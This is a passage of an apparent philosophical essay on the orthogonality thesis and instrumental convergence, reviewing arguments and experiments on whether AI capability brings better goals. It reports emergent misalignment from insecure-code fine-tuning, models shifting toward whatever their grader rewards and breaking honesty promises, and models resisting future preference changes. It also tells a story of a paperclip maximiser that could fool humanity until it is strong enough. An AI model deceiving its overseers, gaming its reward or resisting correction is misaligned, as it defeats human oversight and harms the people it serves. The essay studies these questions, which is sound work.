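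The rocks and diamonds example shows why coherence at a time is too weak a standard for predicting what a superintelligence would do. An agent that meets only this standard may be poor at any project that outlasts its goals. The machines people worry about can carry out plans over years, so they need some way of sticking to an aim. In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one participant thought people would probably build AIs that judge the future by their own present values, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that are not. This could be true even if Southan and colleagues are right that rationality permits an agent to drop its goals.

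### Promises, rivals and the environment

Two of Bostrom's four exceptions involve other agents, and Miller and colleagues think these cases are more important than they look. Suppose the island's electricity company can supply the sand-counter now in return for a payment later. The sand-counter can count ten million grains if it gets electricity and doesn't pay, eight million if it gets electricity and pays, and two million without electricity. Once it has the electricity, it does better by not paying. The company foresees this and refuses to supply it.

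The sand-counter could solve the problem by making itself care about promises for their own sake. It could rewrite its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as badly as losing five million grains. Paying would then be worth eight million and cheating only five million, so it would pay. If the company can see the rewrite, it will supply the electricity, and the sand-counter will count eight million grains instead of two, so its original goal of counting sand gives it a reason to make the change.

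According to Miller and colleagues, three conditions account for most cases like this. The agent expects the change to serve its old utility function, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent that deals repeatedly with the same partners may have less need to change, because a reputation for honesty can also earn their trust. But a machine that can rewrite itself loses less by cheating, because it can win back trust with another rewrite. Its reputation therefore gives others less assurance. A deposit that the company could keep if the agent broke its promise would solve the problem without any change of goal, though not every promise allows one.

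Miller and colleagues use these cases to distinguish two orthogonality theses. The strong thesis is that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal in any environment. (Arbital's "strong form" is a different claim, about how hard such agents are to build.) The weak thesis is that almost any such pair is compatible in some environment. They reject the strong thesis and keep the weak one. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it can keep any goal. One that faces a few powerful agents will probably change its goals somewhat. In extreme competition among equals, agents would give up almost everything they originally wanted and end up with nearly the same utility function, one suited to survival.

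An instrumentally rational agent might change its goals to survive, as in a story about a paperclip maximiser that fears its programmers will switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but realises they wouldn't believe it. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, later adds human flourishing, and makes its code easier to read so that people can check it. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It now worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism to restore the old goal, and uses a lot of computing power to look for it. An agent that protects its goals would therefore protect its current ones, including any it adopted as a bargain.

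The story is encouraging, but it depends on people being able to tell when a machine is only pretending to change its goals. Miller and colleagues say that the machine's best option would have been to keep its utility function and fool humanity until it was strong enough to act. A more intelligent machine would presumably be better at deceiving people. The agents at the end of the story have also converged on what helps them survive, which may not be good for anyone else.

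These examples count more against the strong thesis than against Bostrom. He claims that intelligence and goals could "in principle" be combined, which matches the weak version, and he lists social reasons for changing goals among his exceptions.

### Goals that change with understanding

The sand-counter that bargains with the electricity company chooses its new goal, whereas Totschnig's argument in *Fully Autonomous AI* is about goal changes that come from learning. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on his work, sets out the view he opposes. On that view, even if an agent can alter its utility function, it will never choose an action that it predicts will do so, because it would then stop maximising what it maximises now. "Never" is too strong, as the ultimatum shows. Totschnig thinks the view may hold for a system with a narrow, fixed model of its task, but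 that a general AI has to interpret its goal through its understanding of the world, which develops.

Suppose the sand-counter starts out believing that the beach is a fixed heap of grains. It then learns that waves carry sand away and bring more, that storms break grains apart, and that no sharp boundary separates sand from gravel or silt. It now has to decide what a full count would be. The advice to preserve its goal doesn't help, because it needs to know which of several possible counts that goal is. It may end up with a goal quite unlike its original one without ever deciding to change it.

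If the sand-counter could foresee this, it might try to avoid it. Everitt and colleagues note that if an agent's utility function changes as it learns, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning in that way. But learning is also useful. Suppose studying geology would raise the accuracy of the sand-counter's count from 80 to 95 per cent, with some chance that it would lose interest in sand altogether. If that chance is 10 per cent, studying is worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5, more than the 80 it has now. If the chance is 20 per cent, studying is worth only 76, and the sand-counter should not study geology. So an agent that wants to be as capable as possible may accept some risk to its goal.

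Totschnig's argument is strongest for vague goals stated in terms of a changing picture of the world. It is weaker if engineers can fix a goal's meaning separately from that picture, so that the machine can learn geology and still count by its original rule. Even if understanding does change a machine's goals, it doesn't necessarily improve them. Totschnig's example of a person who leaves a political cause for their family shows that people's goals change, but other people make the opposite change.

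Olav Vassend, quoted by Müller and Cannon, asks why writers on decision theory ignore the possibility of updating utilities. They have a standard rule for revising probabilities in light of new evidence, but no comparable rule for utilities. One explanation is that a fixed utility function can cover many cases that look like updates. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is false and another if it is true. When it finds a proof, it starts pursuing something different, but its utility function hasn't changed.

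This explanation doesn't cover someone who comes to care about something that wasn't part of their earlier values. Theorists could always invent a utility function that already allowed for it, but they would then face the same difficulty as Häggström with the persuadable maximiser. The expected utility formula permits such a change but provides no way to tell when it would be an improvement.

Engineers could try to supply that standard by building a machine with a rule for revising its utilities. But if the machine judged the future by its present utilities, it would usually have a reason to delete the rule, for the same reason the sand-counter refuses the technician's offer. It would keep the rule only if its present goals gave it a reason to, such as a final goal of coming to want whatever it found most worth wanting.

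## What experiments on trained AI systems show about ability and values

Researchers can test what existing AI systems pursue and how this changes as the systems become more capable. One skilled system with a worthless goal is enough to show that the combination is possible at that level of skill. Researchers need to test many systems to learn which combinations of skill and goals are likely, and the answer depends on how people train them.

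### Training by reward

Dung argues that there is some reason to think current AI research already separates goals from ability. Most leading systems go through some form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, a reward function scores the results, and a training program makes high-scoring actions more frequent. In the standard version, engineers choose the reward function, and the same methods can train a system to excel at almost any function. Even a large model capable of very sophisticated processing can learn to maximise something as simple as a video game score.

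He also mentions systems that competently maximise a badly chosen reward. Some game-playing systems collect points without playing the game as its designers intended, for example by moving in circles forever. They are close to real sand-counters, and they show that skill can go with a pointless aim. But their skill is narrow, so Müller and Cannon could dismiss them as they dismissed AlphaGo.

Dung is unsure whether such varied rewards could also produce very broad abilities, and he admits that his argument has other limits. He uses "goal" to mean only a pattern in what a system does. His argument may not extend to systems that learn in other ways, because it is harder to say what their final goals would be. Some philosophers think a system trained purely to reproduce examples can't have goals at all. The argument also doesn't fit the machines Russell proposes, which have to work out what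 people want, because nobody gives them a fixed reward function.

Even in reinforcement learning, the choice of reward doesn't always determine the goal a system learns. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite an agent that learned to run to the right through a video game level, although its designers had rewarded it for collecting a coin. This counts against Dung's suggestion that the reward function determines a system's final goal, but not against the separation of goals from ability, because the agent skilfully pursued a goal its designers hadn't intended.

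### Fine-tuning that changes more than the task

Language models learn to predict text before they undergo reinforcement learning, so Dung's argument only partly covers them. Heylighen thinks orthogonality doesn't apply to them because their training doesn't separate knowledge from values. If he is right, it should be hard to change a model's values without disturbing its knowledge.

Jan Betley and colleagues came across a test of this by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of examples of computer code with security flaws. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent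 misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was about 20 per cent on eight questions they had picked afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour, but 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. They fine-tuned two copies of each open model, one on insecure code and one on secure code, and asked both to complete 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". For DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, the copy trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code began its answer with "track them down and confront them with a gun".

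The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Both were very large, and across all the models the effect tended to be stronger in larger ones (a correlation of 0.67). On a ten-point scale of alignment, the insecure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.06 points below the secure copy in one run and 4.42 points below in the other. Models that started out better aligned also lost more alignment. Size is only a rough measure of ability, but there is no sign here that more capable models keep their good values better.

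This supports Heylighen in one way. Training on a narrow task changed what the models said about friendship and power, so their values are not stored separately by topic, where engineers could change one without affecting the rest. Railton's hypothesis that competence and ethics have a common root would also predict wide effects. But the training set was only 5,400 pieces of code, so DeepSeek-V3.1 presumably kept most of its knowledge of the world even though its values changed a lot. The change is also easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) restored a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples.

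This reasoning fails if fine-tuning merely made the models stupid. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that most earlier tests could confuse bad values with lost ability. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of examples and gave them 3,202 test items on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. They counted only coherent answers, measured capability separately and left out any item on the subject of the fine-tuning. For 12 of the 13 sets they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost none of the effect. So the change in the models' conduct came from the training answers and was more than general damage from fine-tuning.

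A model can also learn the narrow task without the wider change. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies at intervals during training and found that, on average, a model had learned 93 per cent of the task before misalignment appeared. When they stopped training there, the model wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules but found no strong runs that stayed better aligned while fitting the training examples equally well. The two results may be compatible, since a model can keep fitting its examples more closely long after it has mostly learned the task.

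Researchers disagree about why the change spreads. Wang and colleagues compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several changed patterns that seemed to represent misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" that controlled the effect most strongly. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, artificially strengthened such patterns in well-behaved models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. On this account, a model learns many sets of values from human writing, including those of both heroes and villains, and later training selects among them. This fits Heylighen's view that models absorb values along with knowledge, but not his confidence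 that those values will be good.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the answer after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of –0.73 between distance and evilness. When they rewrote the same content in another form, such as by turning bad medical advice into computer code, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. If the model had simply become evil, format should not have made so much difference. Domingues and colleagues likewise found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

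Whichever explanation is right, the experiments are evidence that a system can have broad ability without good values, even when it has far more knowledge than a game-playing program. They are weaker evidence of how likely this is, because the researchers deliberately trained the models on bad examples, and most of the open models resisted the effect.

### Preferences that become more coherent

None of this shows that a language model has a final goal. A model could write about guns without pursuing anything. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for something closer to a goal by testing whether models' preferences fit a utility function. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models again and again which of two outcomes they would prefer. They then gave each outcome an average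 utility μ and a variance σ² (a measure of how much the utility fluctuates), chosen to fit the answers to this formula:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx – μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

The left side is the probability that the model picks outcome x over outcome y. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. In an invented example, a kayak has an average utility of 1.0, a parrot has 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.32. The difference of 0.6 divided by √0.64 is 0.75. Φ(0.75) is about 0.77, so the model should choose the kayak 77 per cent of the time. If no set of numbers fits the model's answers, its preferences are not coherent.

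The fit improved as models grew larger. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When answering open-ended questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

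These preferences were coherent but not especially wise. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their preferences, as Bostrom's argument about goal preservation predicts. Mazeika and colleagues stress, however, that this doesn't show present models actively resisting change.

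The preferences of different models grew more alike with scale. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers train large models on much the same text. That would explain shared mistakes as well as shared insights, so the similarity need not mean that cleverer models are all finding the moral truth, as a moral realist might hope.

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models carry out what they chose, rather than just say which outcome was better. The models picked between questions to answer, jobs to start on, and longer or shorter versions of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. More capable models also had stronger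 and more coherent preferences. Some of these preferences have no obvious source in training, which often rewards models for doing tedious work. The models have something like preferences of their own, but avoiding tedious work and unwelcome truths is not a sign of moral insight.

Such preferences may not be goals. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. The researchers first worked out the utilities of seven models, which predicted 94 per cent of the models' further choices. They then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model ranked either high or low, such as saving the lives of people of a particular nationality. Judges who didn't know which outcome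 was at stake compared the pieces.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An explicit appeal for effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is no better than chance. Yet the models could write better when asked, and they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful.

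Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model in other contexts. *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise notes that what people and language models say they prefer often differs from what they do. A ranking that never affects what a model does is not a final goal. Zhou and Ackerman's result doesn't show that the models have no goals, though. A conscientious surgeon may like one patient more than another and still operate equally well on both.

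There is fairly good evidence that capable models develop coherent *preferences* under present training, but much less evidence that they develop coherent *goals*. We also can't judge whether the preferences are good from their coherence or its growth.

### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues come closer to testing what a model pursues. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever the grader scores highly. As long as the grader gives high scores to what the developers intend, both kinds of model behave the same way, so an observer can't tell them apart.

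The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different large set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the copies behave differently, the difference comes from their beliefs about the grader and the leadership, and its direction shows which of the two they follow.

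They applied this test to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had become more sensitive to the grader, not simply more dishonest. When it believed the grader wanted honesty, it kept its promise more reliably than the early version did. Preferences about coding style showed a similar trend across 14 tests, while the models' tendency to favour users over developers, or the reverse, changed comparatively little. In a different model that had learned to cheat on tests for reward, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original.

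This is evidence about how likely greater skill is to bring better goals. Training that was meant to make a model more capable also made it more inclined to follow the grader rather than the people it was supposed to serve, and nothing suggests that the added skill improved its goals. However, the evidence comes from one training run, and from versions of the model that had not had the safety training developers normally add. The trend was also clearer on some tasks than on others.

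The finding also complicates Dung's account. Suppose engineers reward a model for preventing dengue fever. On that account, the model's final goal, in the thin sense, is preventing fever. A model that follows the grader would also prevent fever, but it would switch to counting sand if it came to believe that the grader now rewarded that. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification, but their method can't determine which kind a model is.

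### Errors without a goal

Bostrom's superintelligence pursues its goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, doubt that capable systems will usually fail in that way. They ask whether a model that does the wrong thing does the same wrong thing every time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or a different wrong thing on each attempt. They split its error into two parts:

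Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Imagine four machines that each count a box of 100 grains twice:

| Machine | Its two counts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
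|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| C | 100, 120 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| D | 96, 108 | 4 | 36 | 40 | 0.9 |

A's errors are consistent, while B's are random. D is the most accurate of the four, but its error-incoherence is higher than A's or C's. Rising error-incoherence can therefore mean that consistent errors are disappearing faster than random ones.

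Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025 on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question or repair. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance between attempts. Even among attempts at a single question, the longer half were less consistent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones.

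The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

This may be compatible with the finding that preferences become more coherent with capability, because the experiments measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between two short descriptions and averaged over many answers. A model could rank outcomes consistently in such a test and still fail to carry out the steps needed to reach the one it prefers.

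If the pattern continues, advanced systems will fail more often through accidents than by consistently pursuing a worthless goal. That makes a real sand-counter somewhat less likely as a by-product of present training, but it doesn't affect whether one is possible. It also doesn't support the view that intelligence improves goals, because a model that fails at random isn't pursuing anything better.

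There is an important exception when developers reward the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives behind their tasks were roughly right. They worry that if the objective were wrong, variance and other errors would shrink as models improved, leaving the mistake in the reward as the main source of failure. The versions of o3 that followed their grader may be an early case of this.

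### Solving problems and judging which are worth solving

A system without good final goals might still be a good judge of what is worth doing in a more limited sense, as scientists need to be when they choose a project. If this judgment came automatically with skill at solving problems, that would at least suggest that the different parts of what critics call general intelligence tend to appear together.

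In 2026 AI systems became very good at mathematics. According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of the FrontierMath test, after it had already helped to solve long-open mathematical problems. Finding a proof takes much judgment about which approach is promising, but whoever states the theorem supplies the aim, and a proof either works or fails.

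Choosing between research projects offers no such check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and other models that lead on general tests of agents performed at about chance level.

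The sample is small. Sixty per cent of 92 pairs is about 55, compared with the 46 expected from guessing, and each model's margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way. The models were also judged against the opinions of researchers who agreed only 53 per cent of the time before talking to each other, so a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions.

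Studies of whole projects show a similar weakness. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, and the best achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on 936 AI agents that produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. In blind comparisons, the agents' studies scored higher than recent human papers for rigour and clarity, but lower for novelty and significance. Some 89 per cent of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, against 20 per cent of the agents'. Without direction, the agents kept returning to small variations on existing tests.

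People who use the newest models notice the same thing. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one user's impression, but if it is accurate, the model fits Bostrom's 2012 definition of intelligence better than his 1998 one, which included general wisdom.

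The gap between AI systems' skill at reaching goals and their judgment about which goals are worth pursuing may not last. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing some of the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the systems still struggle with research judgment and with planning experiments. One likely reason is that developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof but have no comparable score for a well-chosen project. If so, the weakness comes from current training methods, and better ways of scoring judgment might remove it.

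The results so far show that an AI system can be very good at solving the problems it is given without being equally good at judging which problems to take on, and that current training tends to produce such systems. Müller and Cannon therefore can't assume that the things people do well always occur together.

But judging research is different from choosing final goals. The researchers who scored the proposals already wanted to make AI safe, and were judging which project would help most. A sand-counter with excellent research judgment would know which study of tides would improve its count, and it could score 100 per cent on Baig and colleagues' test without caring about anyone's safety. A model that scored no better than chance might care a great deal about people's safety but be a poor judge of research. These tests therefore give no evidence either way on whether intelligence improves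 final goals.

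## Which notion of intelligence the risk argument needs

People have to decide how much to worry about capable machines with bad final goals, even if nobody yet knows whether intelligence improves a machine's final goals. The orthogonality thesis states only that such machines are possible. This is easy to confuse with the claims that they are likely, given how people train machines, and that they are the default, meaning what people will get unless they take special steps to prevent it.

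### Possible, likely and default

An outcome can be the default without being likely. Milk goes sour by default, but most people drink it fresh because they refrigerate it. Similarly, bad goals could be the default for capable machines and still be rare if engineers knew how to prevent them and did so.

The word "orthogonal" adds to the confusion. The thesis is only that clever machines with bad goals are possible, which doesn't make them likely, just as a thousand coins could all land heads but almost certainly won't. But statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", so a reader may think the thesis is that a machine's intelligence is no guide at all to what it wants. Disaster then seems almost certain if the reader also assumes that a machine's goal is like a random draw from all possible goals, and that very few of these leave any room for people. None of this follows from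 the thesis, and Bostrom himself doesn't expect a random draw, since he thinks a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

People can worry about AI without thinking that disaster is the most likely outcome. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent. Hinton's estimate implies that people will probably survive, but it is high enough to justify a lot of safety research. Bostrom's 2014 book goes further by outlining an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

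### Aaronson's "Pretty Large Angle Thesis"

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts the first claim and doubts the other two. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he rejects the orthogonality thesis "in its practically-relevant version" and says he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He doesn't say how large the angle is. Statisticians can represent a correlation as the cosine of an angle, so a right angle means a correlation of 0, and an angle of 80 degrees, for example, means a correlation of about 0.17. At 80 degrees, more intelligent minds would tend to have slightly better goals, with many exceptions.

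Aaronson's main argument is that if intelligence and goals were unrelated in practice, education would only make people better at pursuing the goals they already had, and nobody could regard it as a means of moral improvement. He thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and he credits it with helping to abolish slavery and emancipate women. He may be right about people, but students already have some capacity to care about others, and education may work by extending it. One commenter on his blog pointed out that evolution gave people both their kind and their competitive drives, whereas engineers will choose a machine's basic drives.

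Aaronson also calls the Second World War a test of the thesis, arguing that the more moral side won partly because it attracted cleverer and more thoughtful people. This is a weak test, since the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union and many of the Allies' scientists had fled persecution.

He grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with an IQ of 180 care mostly about heroin. But he thinks that when intelligence and good goals are this far apart, somebody has usually made an effort to separate them. His view of the default is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's. Experiments on trained models are some evidence against it. Training on a few thousand pieces of insecure code made some large models express violent wishes, and OpenAI's o3 became more inclined to follow its grader during training that aimed only at capability. Neither result took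 much effort, although these systems were far from superintelligent and the versions of o3 tested had not had safety training.

Aaronson also doubts that a powerful AI will pursue a single goal. He thinks that if one of its goals were to pursue and apply wisdom, it would not turn people into paperclips. That may be true, but somebody would first have to train a machine to have this goal. He puts the chance that the race to build generative AI will be central to human extinction at about 2 per cent. He and Hinton therefore disagree about how likely a disaster is, and no argument about which minds are possible could settle that.

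### An agent with random desires

Suppose Aaronson is wrong, and a superintelligence's goals have nothing to do with its intelligence. Bostrom thinks it would probably be dangerous because, whatever it wanted, it would probably seek survival and resources. Gallow tests this idea, called instrumental convergence, with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants, for the sake of argument, that her desires are a random draw from all possible desires, though he thinks it reasonable to object that training an agent for a task might make it want to do that task. He then asks what instrumental rationality alone would make her likely to do.

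Gallow represents Sia's desires by a function that gives each possible world a number, much like a utility function. He uses "random" to mean three things. Every world has the same expected number. Each world's number is as likely to be above that average by a given amount as below it by the same amount. Learning how much Sia likes some worlds gives us no information about how much she likes the rest.

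Under these assumptions, if Sia faces a one-off choice between any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. Suppose she can seize a power station or dance the Macarena. For every set of desires that favours seizing the power station, an equally probable set with her likes and dislikes reversed favours dancing.

When there are three or more acts, one can be more likely than another to come out best. In the example below, each act leads to different worlds, all the results of an act are equally likely, and Sia's desires follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

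| Act | Number of possible results | Spread of its expected utility | Chance that it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.00 | 38% |
| B | 2 | 0.71 | 33% |
| C | 4 | 0.50 | 29% |

The spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which for B is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. Act A leads to one world, which Sia might love or hate. Act C's expected utility is an average over four worlds, so it varies less. A is therefore more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst.

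Sia therefore tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. This doesn't obviously make her dangerous, because inventing new technology or improving her own mind would make the future harder for her to predict. An attempt to kill everyone would also leave a lot to chance, since its result would depend on how people responded.

Gallow finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of choices. The first is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between a boat and a bicycle, or accept new desires that will make her choose the bicycle. She may care how she gets a thing as well as what she gets, so getting the bicycle through new desires is a third outcome. Keeping her desires lets her pick the better of the other two. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two times out of three. Gallow claims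 only that the chance is above half in decisions like this one, and he expects the same mechanism to work in many others.

The remaining bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose a different prize is offered each day for ten days, and the game ends when Sia takes one. The first prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. This bias can work against power and survival, even though it may look like a desire for them. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Other things being equal, the bias makes her much more likely to play.

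He concludes that instrumental rationality supports Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly, because one act can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

One reader of Gallow's draft objected that his examples don't include actions like gaining resources or improving technology, which are useful because of what an agent can do later. The reader proposed a world with a million time steps, where Sia could spend the early ones gaining control over the later ones, and expected most random desires to favour doing so. Gallow replied that two biases would have opposite effects. More plans begin with gaining power, which makes Sia more likely to start that way, but those plans also leave more to chance, which makes it less likely. He did not know which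 bias would be stronger.

The reader seems to have found a real limit of the mirror-image argument. It applies to complete plans, but the same first step can suit opposite plans. An agent that wants the sand counted and an agent that wants to prevent the count could both use a boat. Another reader suspected that Sia's liking for one world would tell us something about her liking for similar worlds. If she loves a world with a million paperclips, she will presumably not be indifferent to one with a million and one. Unlike random desires, real goals have structure, and resources are plainly useful for many of them. But anyone who relies on this needs to know something about the machine's goals, not just that it is rational.

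### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, thinks the argument has a gap at an earlier step. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. Bostrom adds that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, and Sharadin asks what "promotes" means.

On the natural account, an action promotes a goal by making its achievement more likely, but it is hard to say more likely than what. Comparing the action with doing nothing fails in a case Sharadin imagines. Artie has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it only if he does nothing further. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

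We might instead compare the chance of success after the action with the chance just before it, but this standard can give absurd results. Suppose Artie now has the job and wants tenure. The chance of tenure is 0.95 with regular publications, 0.75 with sporadic ones and 0.001 with none. Artie is conscientious, with a 0.88 probability of publishing regularly, 0.10 of publishing sporadically and 0.02 of not publishing. The chance of tenure beforehand is therefore 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 0.91. Publishing sporadically lowers that chance to 0.75, so by this standard it works against the goal.

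Sharadin's solution is to name the alternative whenever we say that an action promotes a goal. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure when the alternative is never publishing, but not when it is publishing regularly. Bostrom then has to name an alternative too, and this can make an alarming claim harmless. For example, a man called Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This is no reason to avoid Brett unless he is likely to face that choice.

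Likewise, almost any agent would do better by acquiring extreme resources than by acquiring none, but agents will rarely have only those two options. The more worrying claim is that almost any agent would do better with extreme resources than with moderate ones, and Sharadin thinks this is false. A person who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class should avoid the million.

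On a rival account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. Sharadin argues that this doesn't help Bostrom either. Each grain the sand-counter counts brings the world closer to a full count, but building a power station doesn't, because a power station isn't part of the goal. By that standard, buying sieves wouldn't promote the count either, so the account seems to leave out most ordinary preparation. Its supporters usually add that raising the chance of success also counts, but Sharadin replies that this again requires naming an alternative.

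Extreme resources would help with an open-ended goal, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, but Sharadin argues that nobody has shown that most superintelligences would have goals like this. Even when extreme resources would be useful, trying to get them can be difficult and risky. Many people would like to have millions of dollars but sensibly don't devote their lives to getting them.

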